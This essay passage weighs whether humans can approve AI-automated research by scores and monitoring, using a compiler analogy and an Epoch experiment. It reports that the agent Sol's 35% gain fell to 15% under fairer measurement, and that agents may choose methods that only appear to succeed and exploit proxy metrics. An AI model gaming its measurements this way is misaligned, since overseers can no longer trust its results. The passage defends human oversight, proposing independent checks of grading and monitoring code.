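*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automated AI research, describes two broad views. Some observers expect full automation, which could rapidly accelerate AI's capabilities and make AI harder for people to understand and control. Others see AI in research as a mundane extension of existing tools.

People who take the second view can point to compilers, which turn code into machine instructions that few programmers read. Not having to read them let people build much more complex software. On this view, an approver needs reliable scores and monitoring, which can cover every change, rather than an understanding of each one. Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, much of the work produces measurable results. Epoch's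 experiment partly supports this position, since a fairer measurement was enough to cut Sol's gain from 35% to 15%.

However, people had to read the transcripts to learn that the first measurement was unfair. A compiler also follows fixed rules that millions of programs test every day, while an agent chooses its own method and may choose one that only appears to succeed. Huxiu points out that games and proofs can be checked automatically but new scientific ideas and trade-offs between values cannot, and that AI systems exploit the substitute measures people use instead. When an agent also wrote the scoring program, a good score is evidence only if someone has checked that program independently.

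The case for late approval is strongest when the approver can repeat the measurement with tools that the agent did not write or change. For example, a faster training program can be suitable for late approval if separate software confirms that it produces an equally good model in less time. For grading, reward and monitoring programs, a person should read the code and work out the right result for a few cases by hand, including some that should fail. This takes far less time than reading all the code, and the approver can keep it manageable by refusing any pull request that changes both a model's training and the test used to evaluate that model.
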